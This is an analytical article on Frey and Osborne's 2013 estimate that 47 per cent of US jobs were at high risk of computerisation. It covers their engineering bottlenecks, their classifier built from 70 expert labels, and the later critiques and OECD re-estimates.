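# Frey and Osborne's engineering bottlenecks and automation probabilities

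## What the study asked, and the three bottlenecks it named

In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne (now Maike Osborne), a machine-learning researcher, asked how much paid work computers and robots could take over. They named three "engineering bottlenecks", which are kinds of ability that many jobs need and that they judged machines could not yet supply: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gave each of 702 US occupations a probability of computerisation and concluded that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations at high risk. By computerisation they meant automating jobs with computer-controlled equipment, including robots and driverless vehicles as well as software. An occupation is a category such as "cashier", a job is one worker's post within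 it, and a task is a single unit of the work.

The study appeared as a working paper dated 17 September 2013. It drew on a workshop, "Machines and Employment", that Oxford's engineering department hosted with a programme of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute within the university. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published the paper in 2017 with "only minor changes", according to *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a University of Oxford case study of the paper's influence.

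### What the authors measured

Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do the work, and made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". That number can be much lower than the number of jobs machines could do. Where labour is cheap, a capable machine may not pay for itself. Regulators may also forbid it or be slow to permit it. California and Nevada, for example, were still changing their laws to allow driverless cars when the paper came out. Technology also creates employment, since a cheaper product leaves buyers with money for other things and firms move into industries where productivity is high. The study covers only job losses, and it holds the mix of jobs fixed at 2010.

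Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, went further and wrote that their 2013 study "wasn't even a prediction". They were less guarded in the study itself, where they described high-risk jobs as ones that could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two".

### The task model

Economists already had a theory of which work computers take over. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) proposed looking at the tasks people do at work and asking whether a computer could perform each one. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is an example. A task is non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them into a program. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know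 more than we can tell." A skilled driver, for example, cannot pass on the skill by teaching a theory of the motor car. Autor, Levy and Murnane also distinguished manual from cognitive work, which gives four categories of tasks.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace much of this labour. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing others. Computers make this labour more productive. |
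| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of this labour. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers make little difference either way. |

The scheme fitted the past well. Autor and colleagues found that US labour shifted from routine tasks to non-routine cognitive ones from the 1970s, with the shift concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest. But by 2013, two everyday tasks they had given as examples of non-routine work, driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque, had begun to look like doubtful examples. Google had announced in October 2010 that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne argued that engineers now understood driving and handwriting well enough to automate many related tasks. They predicted that legal writing and truck driving would soon be automated too, but that persuading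 would not.

This could be read as refuting the task model or as only moving its boundary. Autor and colleagues had hedged, writing that driving called for capabilities that nobody could "at present" reduce to programmable rules. They also noted that pattern-recognising software was under development, though it had played little part so far. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, later described machine learning as a way round Polanyi's difficulty, because the machine infers from human examples the rules that people apply but cannot state. On that reading, driving becomes something like a routine task once a machine has learned it. The Oxford economist Susskind prefers a new hypothesis about what machines can do, with the old one as a special case. Frey and Osborne use both descriptions, writing that computerisation has spread beyond routine tasks and that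 machine learning allows tasks to be "routinised by means of pattern recognition". The label matters little for their purposes, because they needed a way to tell which non-routine tasks machines would take over.

### Specification, and what data contribute to it

Frey and Osborne's test is whether engineers can specify the problem, a criterion they took from earlier work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. A problem is specified when the criteria for success are quantifiable and someone can readily check whether an attempt meets them. This is a weaker requirement than the 2003 definition, because someone must be able to state what counts as having done the task, but not the rules for doing it.

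Data help developers test a machine against the range of situations it will meet. The developers of a handwriting recogniser, for example, need samples in many styles to tell whether it copes with more than one. Data also give developers a standard for judging the machine's output. Human experts translate United Nations documents into six languages, so Google could score its translation algorithms by how closely they reproduced the experts' versions.

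Frey and Osborne then claimed that, outside the bottlenecks, it was "largely already technologically possible to automate almost any task", provided that somebody gathers enough data. They supported this with examples. Fraud detection was almost completely automated. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan-Kettering were using IBM's Watson computer for diagnosis and treatment plans, Symantec's Clearwell system had sorted more than 570,000 legal documents in two days, and hospitals had robots that carried food and prescriptions. In most of these examples, a machine did one task, or part of one, within somebody's job. They fall far short of showing that almost any task could be automated, and Frey and Osborne themselves conceded that many of the occupations affected were "still far from fully computerisable".

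So the claim is better treated as a premise than as a finding, and the study's results depend on it. If the list of bottlenecks omits a real obstacle, every occupation it protects will look automatable.

### The production function

Frey and Osborne also stated the argument in symbols, with a production function, a formula that relates an economy's output to what goes into it:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) · L_NS^β, with β between 0 and 1

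Q is output. L_S is labour in tasks susceptible to computerisation, C is computer capital (the stock of computers and computer-controlled equipment), and L_NS is labour in non-susceptible tasks. The exponent β sets the weight of non-susceptible labour in output. Autor and colleagues had used the same formula with routine labour in the place of L_S and non-routine labour in the place of L_NS. The change lets L_S include non-routine work that machines can now learn. (The working paper's own sentence on this point has L_NS where the argument requires L_S.)

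The production function adds L_S and C together, so one unit of computer capital replaces exactly one unit of susceptible labour. When the price of computing falls, the wage for susceptible tasks must fall too, or employers would buy machines instead. Workers then move towards non-susceptible tasks according to their comparative advantage. More computer capital makes labour in those tasks more productive, because an extra unit of it adds β · ((L_S + C) / L_NS)^(1−β) to output, which rises with C. If β is one half, quadrupling the ratio (L_S + C) / L_NS doubles that addition.

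The bottlenecks come in as the contents of L_NS:

L_NS = Σ (L_PM,i + L_C,i + L_SI,i), summed from i = 1 to n

Here L_PM is labour in perception and manipulation tasks, L_C in creative intelligence tasks and L_SI in social intelligence tasks. Frey and Osborne do not define the index i, which presumably numbers the tasks. Taken literally, the sum makes an hour of negotiation a perfect substitute for an hour of surgery, which they probably did not mean. The equation is better read as a list, implied to be complete, of the kinds of task that still need people. Frey and Osborne did not use either equation to calculate the 47 per cent. They estimated no value of β, and explained that they could not test a model of this sort on data because most of the technology was not yet in wide use.

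### Perception and manipulation

In 2013, robots could identify basic geometric shapes reasonably well, thanks to better sensors and lasers. They were much worse at identifying objects and their properties in a cluttered scene. Homes are full of irregular objects and cramped spaces where a wheeled machine gets stuck, whereas supermarkets, factories and airports are designed for large wheeled objects. *Future of Employment Presentation Slides* therefore predicted automated workers in warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes or offices.

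Poor perception makes it hard for a robot to handle objects, especially irregular ones. Many applications repeat a task thousands of times a day with small variations, which the robots of the time could not handle reliably. Robots also need failure recovery, the ability to notice and correct a mistake such as dropping an object. It was also difficult to plan the sequence of movements that takes an object from one place to another, and to build a gripper as soft, yielding and sensitive to touch as a human hand. Industry had workarounds for most of these problems, but each worked only for a narrow range of tasks. Frey and Osborne thought the problems unlikely to be "fully resolved in the next decade or two", though they expected gradual improvement to ease this bottleneck before the other two.

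### Creative intelligence

For creativity, Frey and Osborne relied on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who defined it as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are both novel and valuable. They regarded novelty as fairly easy to produce. A drawing program called AARON had generated thousands of line drawings, which galleries had exhibited around the world, and David Cope's EMI software composed music reminiscent of particular composers. Machines could even do some of the creative work of statisticians, such as designing models for data. Value is the hard part, because a program needs some statement of what people find good to judge its own output, and people cannot state this clearly enough to encode it. Their values also change over time and differ between cultures. Frey and Osborne gave the example of a subtle joke, which would require a store of knowledge as rich as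 a human being's and some way to measure subtlety.

This argument applies the specification test again, since it depends on the criterion of success being hard to specify. But it is hard to reconcile with what Frey and Osborne say about data. Nobody wrote down the criteria for a good translation either, and Google used experts' translations instead. A large record of which jokes people laughed at, or which designs they bought, might do the same for creative work, but Frey and Osborne do not discuss this. They add that people would still disagree about whether a computer was really creative, which is probably true but does not settle whether a firm could replace its designers. They forecast that machines were unlikely to automate highly creative occupations "in the next decades", the longest and vaguest of their horizons.

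### Social intelligence

Negotiation, persuasion and care all depend on reading other people and responding to them. By 2013, researchers in affective computing and social robotics had reproduced some aspects of this, but computers still had difficulty recognising natural human emotion in real time, and even more difficulty responding to it intelligently.

Computers also struggled with social interaction when it was limited to text. Frey and Osborne cited the Loebner Prize, an annual competition dating from 1990 in which a judge converses by text with a program and a person simultaneously and tries to tell which is which. No program had yet convinced the judges. Frey and Osborne attributed this to the programs' lack of common sense, a large body of information that people have but find hard to articulate, and that they would have to give to the machine. The contest tests social intelligence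 only indirectly, since a program might persuade a customer or comfort a patient without passing for human. But a program that could not keep up a plausible conversation was unlikely to manage a negotiation.

Frey and Osborne gave no separate time horizon for this bottleneck. They considered one way past it, whole brain emulation (scanning a human brain and copying it digitally), and thought it unlikely to work within a decade or two. Their general conclusion applies the same period to all three bottlenecks, saying that computers were unlikely to replace workers in occupations with complex tasks of these kinds "over the next decade or two". But towards the end of the paper they say that they avoid predicting how many years any bottleneck will last. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the horizons are read as loose expectations that are not used in the calculation.

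### Changing the task to suit the machine

When engineers cannot build a robot that copes with a messy environment, they can sometimes make the environment simpler. Frey and Osborne call this task simplification, and it usually means reducing the variation between repetitions of a task. The factory assembly line simplified the work of the artisan's workshop in this way. Building sites are irregular and exposed to the weather, so construction firms, particularly in Japan, assemble parts of buildings in factories, where robots can do much of the work under controlled conditions. Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, put bar codes on warehouse floors so that its robots could find their way around.

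Autor and colleagues had allowed for this in 2003, citing the economist Herbert Simon's 1960 observation that control of the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Where such control works, a job may be open to automation even though no robot could do it the way people do it now. Osborne and Frey later used this point against critics who stressed how much the work varies within one occupation. They replied that farm labourers in 1900 had somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of them in the developed world eventually adopted the tractor.

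Simplification may remove only part of an obstacle, though. IEET, a technology think tank, points out that Kiva's robots could not take items off shelves. The bar codes therefore solved the navigation problem but not the manipulation problem. Frey and Osborne also give examples only from physical work, and describe no comparable way around the creative and social bottlenecks.

### The model for the method

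After naming the bottlenecks, Frey and Osborne had to find out which occupations depend on them. They followed a study of offshoring, *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* (2009), in which the Princeton economist Blinder ranked 817 occupations by how easily employers could move the work abroad. He estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of US jobs were or would become potentially offshorable. Much of the 2013 paper's framing already appears in Blinder's. He counted the jobs that could move, without estimating how many would, and kept to the mix of jobs that existed in 2004. He looked ahead "some unspecified number of years into the future, perhaps a decade or two", and Frey and Osborne used almost the same words for their 47 per cent figure.

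Both studies relied on O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks, skills and abilities of each occupation. It holds some 20,000 task descriptions, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019), and also scores occupations on a common set of variables. Blinder had hoped to compute his ranking from such variables but gave up. One variable, "communicating with persons outside the organisation", does not distinguish meetings from emails, and it was rated important for editors and telemarketers, whose work is easy to send abroad. So he read the descriptions and scored the occupations by judgement. He admitted that another researcher might not reproduce his scores and that he might unconsciously have fitted them to his beliefs.

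Blinder had also seen the results of ranking occupations without human judgement. In a ranking by the economist Lori Kletzer, lawyers and judges were 96 per cent tradable and data entry keyers 7 per cent. Frey and Osborne cite these results as a warning about O\*NET data, although by Blinder's account Kletzer had used the geographical concentration of employment. Frey and Osborne wanted to avoid the weaknesses of both approaches, so they combined human judgement for 70 occupations with a statistical classifier that used O\*NET variables for all 702.

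## How 70 expert labels became 702 probabilities

### The hand labels

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label the 70 occupations, drawing on the Oxford workshop. They read each occupation's job description and task list in O\*NET and asked whether the tasks could "be sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they considered all its tasks automatable, after some simplification if necessary, and a 0 otherwise. They asked about equipment that already existed and did not specify a date by which the tasks would be automated.

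Thirty-seven occupations received a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals, loan officers and technical writers. The 33 that received a 0 include physicians, clergy, chief executives, fashion designers and plumbers. To limit subjective bias, the group labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. This also kept most borderline cases out of the classifier's training data.

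Frey and Osborne's paper does not give the number of experts who labeled the occupations or explain how they settled disagreements. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, give the number of experts as 70, perhaps confusing it with the number of occupations labeled. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, describes the experts as a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers.

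### The nine variables

To extend the labels to the other occupations, Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET variables to represent the three bottlenecks. Eight measure the level of some ability, skill, knowledge or activity that the job requires. O\*NET's examples of low, medium and high manual dexterity are screwing in a light bulb, packing oranges into crates as quickly as possible, and performing open-heart surgery. The ninth variable, cramped work space, measures how often the job requires people to get into awkward positions.

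The table gives the mean rating for each variable, on a scale of 0 to 100, among occupations with a low (below 0.3), medium, or high (0.7 or more) estimated probability of computerisation.

| Bottleneck | O\*NET variable | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space, awkward positions | 19 | 37 | 31 |
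| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

Coelli and Borland (2019) point out in *Behind the headline number* that O\*NET offered 246 characteristics and that Frey and Osborne gave no detailed reason for choosing these nine. Ratings for design, writing or complex problem-solving could also have represented creative intelligence. The nine variables cover perception least well. None of the three in its group measures how hard it is to recognise objects, which was half of the bottleneck, and cramped work space is only a rough proxy for an unstructured environment.

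### From ratings to a probability

The classifier takes an occupation's nine ratings, written together as x, and computes a latent score f, which Frey and Osborne describe as a continuous "automatability" variable. A logistic function then turns f into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 0.85 gives 0.7, the threshold for high risk. Waiters have a probability of 0.94, which corresponds to an f of about 2.75. Surveyors have 0.38, which corresponds to about −0.49. (The classifier actually averages over a range of plausible values of f, so these are equivalents.)

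The harder step is from x to f. Ordinary logistic regression makes f a weighted sum of the ratings, so that extra originality, for instance, moves f in the same direction in every occupation. A Gaussian process drops that restriction. It begins with a prior, an assumption about f made before any labels come in. Under this prior, the values of f for any set of occupations follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and occupations with similar ratings tend to have similar values. In the version that Frey and Osborne chose, the covariance between two occupations has the form

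κ(x, x′) = s² · exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Here |x − x′| is the distance between the two sets of ratings, ℓ sets how quickly the resemblance fades with distance, and s sets how far f typically is from zero. The labels raise f near occupations labelled 1 and lower it near those labelled 0. For an occupation far from all 70 labelled occupations, f stays close to zero and the probability stays close to 0.5. A probability near 0.5 can therefore mean either that nearby labels conflict or that there are hardly any nearby labels.

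Frey and Osborne also treated their labels as noisy measurements of a true answer, which nobody can check until an occupation has been computerised. The classifier's final score for an occupation can therefore contradict its label.

### What the validation tested

Frey and Osborne split the 70 occupations at random into two halves, trained the classifier on one half and compared its output for the other half with the hand labels. They did this 100 times. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 receives a higher score than a randomly chosen one labelled 0. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Gaussian process they chose averaged 0.894, compared with 0.893 for a second version with a slightly different covariance and 0.827 for the linear model.

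Frey and Osborne fairly concluded that their judgements were "systematically and consistently related" to the O\*NET variables. With only 35 training examples, the classifier usually predicted which occupations the group had considered automatable. But the test cannot show that the group was right. If its members had wrongly believed that computers could do all clerical work, a classifier could have learned to reproduce that mistake and achieved the same AUC.

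The model's accuracy on the 70 labelled occupations may not carry over to the other 632. The test occupations came from the same set of confident cases as the training occupations, so the AUC of 0.894 is weak evidence of how well the model classifies occupations that the group found hard to judge.

The AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate, since it depends only on their order. Frey and Osborne's second measure, the log-likelihood, should help with this, but the published figures are puzzling. A higher log-likelihood is better, and giving each of 35 test occupations a probability of 0.5 would produce 35 × ln(0.5), or about −24. Frey and Osborne report averages of −163.3 for the best model and −205.0 for the linear one. Either they computed these figures on some other basis or the probabilities did badly on the held-out occupations.

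In 2018 Osborne and Frey used the AUC to defend their results against an OECD study that had used a linear model and reached a much lower figure. They argued that both studies took all their information on automatability from the same 70 labels, so the better model was the one that predicted those labels better. That is a reasonable way to choose between two models, but it doesn't test whether the labels are correct.

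### Where the scores contradict the labels

The appendix to the 2013 paper prints the label and score for each of the 70 occupations. At a threshold of 0.7, the scores match 30 of the 37 positive labels and 31 of the 33 negative ones. The classifier was trained on these labels, so the match is not an independent test of its accuracy. The nine disagreements show how far the classifier smoothed the labels.

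Some disagreements between the labels and the scores are minor, such as those for delivery drivers (labelled 1, scored 0.69) and city bus drivers (1, 0.67). Those for surveyors (1, 0.38) and judicial law clerks (1, 0.41) are more serious, because the classifier scored both below 0.5. It also scored hunters and trappers at 0.77 and waiters and waitresses at 0.94, although both were labelled 0. Presumably the waiters' ratings resembled those of occupations labelled 1.

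Osborne and Frey later presented the waiters as a success for the algorithm. In their account, the experts had thought the job non-automatable, the algorithm classified it as automatable, and the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, proved the algorithm right in 2016. Eatsa had opened its first restaurant in San Francisco in 2015, according to Maze's *Eatsa closes all but 2 locations* (2017). Customers ordered quinoa bowls at a kiosk and collected them from a cubbyhole, while workers out of sight prepared the food. By October 2017, six months before Osborne and Frey's article, the chain had closed five of its seven restaurants. It later closed the rest and became a restaurant technology supplier called Brightloom, according to Axios' *Eatsa partners with Starbucks, rebrands as Brightloom* (2019).

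The closures do not prove the score was wrong. Eatsa blamed them on expanding too quickly, and Maze noted that ordering kiosks were rapidly becoming common in other limited-service chains. But such chains mostly employ counter staff, so Eatsa was weak evidence about waiters even while it was doing well. If the algorithm was nevertheless right about waiters, the experts mislabelled an occupation they had felt highly confident about, and they may have mislabelled others.

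An unlabelled occupation's score can't be checked against an expert's judgement, but it can sometimes be compared with the scores of similar occupations. Hairdressers (labelled 0) score 0.11, while barbers, who have no label, score 0.80. Human resources managers score 0.0055 and compensation and benefits managers 0.96, although compensation and benefits specialists score only 0.47.

Brandes and Wattenhofer checked the published scores systematically for oddities. They broke each job into its O\*NET tasks and searched for task probabilities that averaged to the job's published score and were similar for related tasks. Then they left out one job at a time and predicted its score from related tasks in other jobs. For more than half the jobs, the prediction came within 20 percentage points of the published score. For compensation and benefits managers, they predicted 9.1 per cent and preferred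 that to the published 96. For first-line supervisors of production workers, they predicted 83 per cent against a published 1.6 and thought the true figure lay somewhere in between. Because each prediction is derived from the other published scores, the method can show that scores are inconsistent but not which one is correct.

### Were the labels right?

Coelli and Borland consider the labels the weakest part of the method. Their main example is accountants and auditors, who were labelled 1 and scored 0.94. According to O\*NET, these workers interpret records to give advice, interview staff, and design systems that record costs. Under the group's own rule, a single task that computers could not do should have produced a 0. Coelli and Borland suspect that the experts had too little information about the work.

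They also object to the words "conditional on the availability of big data". Collecting information is part of many jobs, and the experts had to assume that somebody had already done it. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations that received a 1, 12 have average or above-average ratings for "getting information". The objection is strong for market research analysts, who spend much of their time collecting information. It matters less for credit analysts, because banks already hold many of the records they use.

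A third suspicion is that technologists overrate technology. Walsh's survey partly tests this. In January and February 2017, Walsh asked three groups which of the same 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades.

| Group | Respondents | Mean number at risk | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 37 |
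| Frey and Osborne's labels | – | 37 | – |

The experts were researchers who had published papers at leading conferences and fellows of a professional society for robotics. The non-experts were readers of an article on the website The Conversation. Both expert groups named significantly fewer occupations than the non-experts did, which is evidence against the idea that working in the field makes people overrate it, at least compared with the public. The experts also predicted later dates for machines that can do most human jobs, and Walsh connects this with their caution about occupations. The non-experts' median was 37, the same as Frey and Osborne's number, perhaps partly because the article had introduced them to the 2013 study before inviting them to take part.

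The survey suggests that the original group gave somewhat too many 1s, judged against a larger sample of specialists. It doesn't replicate the original exactly, because Walsh's question had a time limit and the original did not. The published results also count the occupations without showing which ones people chose, so equal totals could come from different lists. The standard deviation was between 10 and 11 occupations in every group, so people differed widely even though Frey and Osborne had selected these occupations for being easy to classify.

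*The future of employment revisited* (Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge, 2023) reports a survey of 35 machine-learning and industry experts in Austria, carried out in the winter of 2017–18. The experts judged whether technology would take over the characteristic tasks of the country's most common occupations "to a significant degree" within ten years. For accountants, 63 per cent said yes, compared with 18 per cent for waiters. Significant change is a lower bar than full automation, so the accountants' label looks doubtful by this evidence too, while the original 0 for waiters looks sensible.

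### Dexterity as a bottleneck

Coelli and Borland compared each O\*NET variable separately with the published probabilities of computerisation for 698 occupations. All three manipulation variables, which cover dexterity and cramped work, rose with the probability, although they should fall if they are obstacles to automation. The relation was strongest for manual dexterity. An occupation with a probability of 1 would require about 1.07 points more of it than one with a probability of 0, on O\*NET's original scale, where the average among the labelled occupations is 1.79. The six creative and social variables were all lower in occupations with higher probabilities, as the theory requires. Among the 70 hand-labelled occupations, the manipulation variables had no clear relation with automatability.

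This is awkward for the theory but does not refute it. Jobs that require dexterity tend to require little negotiation or originality, as Coelli and Borland acknowledge, so a simple comparison mixes the effects together. Their logistic regression on the 70 labels is a fairer test because it compares occupations that are alike in the other eight variables. In it, manual dexterity and cramped work space both make a label of 1 less likely, as bottlenecks should, but finger dexterity and negotiation have the wrong sign. With nine related variables and only 70 cases, none of these estimates is very reliable. They suggest that the group treated some manual work as hard to automate, but that manual demands lowered the final scores much less than creative or social demands did.

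Frey and Osborne argued that manipulation is the main obstacle to automating the medium-risk group, which contains most installation, maintenance and repair occupations, and that creative and social intelligence protect the low-risk group. Their averages support the claim about the low-risk group better than the one about the medium-risk group. Cramped work is most common in the medium-risk group, at 37 against 31 in the high-risk group. But both kinds of dexterity are slightly higher in the high-risk group, so they cannot explain why medium-risk occupations have lower automation probabilities.

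In a footnote, Coelli and Borland question whether the classifier was flexible enough to represent a true bottleneck, which should block automation by itself, however easy the rest of the job is. A Gaussian process can in principle learn such a rule because it lets the effect of one variable depend on another, but it may not be able to do so from 70 examples. Roofers, who work in the open on awkward surfaces, have an automation probability of 0.90. Frey and Osborne justify high scores in construction by pointing to the spread of prefabrication, but none of the nine variables measures how far builders can move a task into a factory.

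### Why the scores cluster near 0 and 1

Of the 702 occupations, 320 have a printed probability of 0.7 or more, 237 are below 0.3, and 145 fall in between. Frey and Osborne read this as a forecast of two waves of computerisation separated by a "technological plateau", and treated the probabilities as a rough timeline. Osborne and Frey later argued that the scores cluster because the model is confident, and that its success on held-out labels supports that confidence. Coelli and Borland think the clustering is much more likely to be an artefact of fitting a logistic model to labels split almost evenly between 0 and 1.

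A logistic model does not have to produce two clusters. If the nine variables had been poor predictors of the labels, most scores would have stayed near the middle. To that extent, Osborne and Frey are right. But the extreme scores reflect confidence about which label the group would have given, and the group had left out the occupations it was unsure of. Neither fact indicates anything about timing, so the clusters are poor evidence for a plateau.

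The Austrian study shows how much the form of the labels can affect the predictions. Lorenz and colleagues first kept only the 45 occupations on which at least 75 per cent of their experts agreed, labelled each 1 or 0, and fitted a logistic model to survey data on individual workers. The predictions formed two clusters, with 45 per cent of Austrian workers above a probability of 0.7. The researchers then used the share of experts who had said yes as the label, so an evenly split panel counted as 0.5. The predictions from this "fractional" model had a single peak, and the proportion of workers above 0.7 fell to 12 per cent. The ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed.

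Lorenz and colleagues find the lower figure more plausible, partly because the fractional model's predictions correlated better with data not used to fit it (0.68, against slightly above 0.6). The comparison is not exact, though, because a score of 0.7 in the fractional model means that about 70 per cent of experts would be expected to say yes, while in the binary model it means a 70 per cent chance that an occupation belongs with the agreed positives. Their 45 per cent also does not confirm Frey and Osborne's 47, since the country, the question and the data all differ.

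The predicted risks also depended on the consensus rule. Accepting a bare majority as a label put the risks between the two results, while requiring 90 per cent agreement raised them above those of the original binary model. Frey and Osborne labelled only the occupations they felt sure of, which resembles the stricter rule and may have pushed their scores towards the extremes in the same way.

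## From probabilities to numbers of jobs, and what employment has done since

### Adding up the jobs

Frey and Osborne took the number of jobs in each occupation in 2010 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and added up the jobs in occupations with a probability of computerisation of 0.7 or more. These made up 47 per cent of the 138.44 million jobs in the 702 occupations, or about 65 million. Another 19 per cent of jobs were in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 per cent were in occupations below 0.3. Frey and Osborne left out some catch-all occupations because O\*NET had no data for them. These had a further 4.6 million jobs, about 3 per cent of US employment.

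This method counts either all of an occupation's jobs or none of them. Carpenters, at 0.72, all count as high risk, while maids and housekeepers, at 0.69, do not. Frey and Osborne gave no reason for drawing the line at 0.7, so Coelli and Borland tried other cut-offs. They also repeated the count with probabilities from their own linear logistic regression on the 70 labels. Their employment data exclude the self-employed, which is presumably why they get 48 per cent at 0.7 instead of Frey and Osborne's 47.

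| Cut-off | Jobs at or above it, published scores (%) | Jobs at or above it, linear model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| 0.6 | 59.7 | 55.7 |
| 0.7 | 48.2 | 53.9 |
| 0.8 | 42.6 | 49.3 |
| 0.9 | 31.2 | 37.6 |
| 0.95 | 16.7 | 30.5 |

Another option is to drop the cut-off, multiply each occupation's jobs by its probability and add up the results. If the probabilities were right, this sum would be the expected number of jobs in fully automatable occupations. Coelli and Borland's figures imply that it would be at least 52 per cent of employment, so the 0.7 cut-off did not inflate the headline figure of 47 per cent. Anyone who thinks that figure is too high has to dispute the probabilities or the assumption that all the jobs in an occupation are equally automatable.

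Other researchers soon applied the scores to employment in other countries. Their estimates of the share of jobs at risk of automation included 35 per cent for Finland and 59 per cent for Germany, according to *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016). These calculations assume that an occupation involves the same work in every country.

### Do workers in one occupation do the same job?

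Arntz and colleagues object that firms usually automate tasks, not whole occupations, and that workers in the same occupation do different tasks. Bookkeeping clerks have a 0.98 probability of automation, but in a US survey only 24 per cent of them did their job without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespersons, who have a probability of 0.92, the figure was 4 per cent.

The bookkeepers' work does seem to vary, but 96 per cent of the salespersons deal with other people, so if their score is wrong, it is wrong for nearly all of them. Dealing with people does not always protect a job, though. Frey and Osborne pointed out that self-service machines had replaced much of cashiers' work even though cashiers work face to face with customers.

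To let the risk differ between workers, Arntz and colleagues used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which people report what they do at work. The data gave only broad occupation codes, so each American respondent matched several of the 702 occupations and therefore had several possible scores. The researchers made a copy of the respondent for each score and fitted a regression:

y_ij = Σ β_n · x_in + ε_ij, summed over the characteristics n

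Here y_ij is the jth score that could belong to respondent i, x_in is the respondent's value on characteristic n, β_n is the weight of that characteristic, and ε_ij is the error. (The model they actually fitted also keeps its predictions between 0 and 1.) They used the regression to predict a probability for each respondent, gave more weight to the copies whose scores were close to the prediction, and refitted the regression. They repeated this until the weights settled, then applied the result to respondents in other countries.

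Only 9 per cent of US workers had a predicted probability of automation of 0.7 or more. The average for 21 OECD countries was also 9 per cent, ranging from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria.

Much of the fall from 47 to 9 percent may come from averaging. A regression prediction is roughly an average for people with similar answers, and averages are less extreme than the numbers that go into them. Suppose half the people who give a certain set of answers work in occupations scoring 0.95, and the other half in occupations scoring 0.25. The regression will predict 0.6 for all of them. Their average risk is unchanged, but the proportion at high risk has fallen from half to zero. This happens whenever people in occupations with different scores give the same survey answers, even if everyone within each occupation does identical work.

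Coelli and Borland take a similar view, attributing most of the gap to differences between occupations that PIAAC data cannot show, because the data have only 39 broad occupation groups and a fixed list of tasks. If they are right, the 9 per cent figure is weak evidence about how much work varies within occupations.

Nedelkoska and Quintini's 2018 study for the OECD covered 32 countries and used a finer classification of occupations. They found 14 per cent of jobs to be at high risk. The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) explains this as at least a 70 per cent chance of automation with current technology. Another 32 per cent of jobs had a probability between 50 and 70 per cent, so 46 per cent were above 0.5. In the 2013 scores, 64 per cent of US jobs were above 0.5 and 48 per cent were above 0.7. The countries differ, but the two methods disagree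 much less at a cut-off of 0.5 than at 0.7, as one would expect if averaging had pulled the OECD's probabilities towards the middle.

### The authors' reply

In 2018 Osborne and Frey answered both studies. They objected that Arntz and colleagues had predicted automatability from workers' sex, education, age and income as well as their tasks. On this approach, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. This is a good objection to a measure of what machines can do, because a doctorate does not change what driving a taxi involves, although education might stand in for tasks that the survey missed. Using education as a predictor also affects the comparison between countries. Arntz and colleagues found that education explained much of the difference between many of the countries and the US, a result that their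 model partly builds in.

The OECD study left out demographic variables, and Osborne and Frey suggested that this might be why it found more jobs at risk. They criticised its less accurate linear model, but such a model does not necessarily give a low count. Coelli and Borland's linear model puts 54 per cent of jobs at high risk, more than the original model did. The survey data are a more likely cause of the low count, and Osborne and Frey made a better argument about them: the OECD's results used broad occupational categories, so two or three of these might account for the entire 14 per cent.

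They also doubted that work varies enough within occupations to explain a gap between 14 and 47 per cent. They thought truck drivers all do much the same job, and the OECD had not published figures showing otherwise. Where work does vary, they expected firms to standardise it so that machines could do it. This is plausible, but firms need time and money to reorganise their work, so the argument is more convincing over several decades than over ten years.

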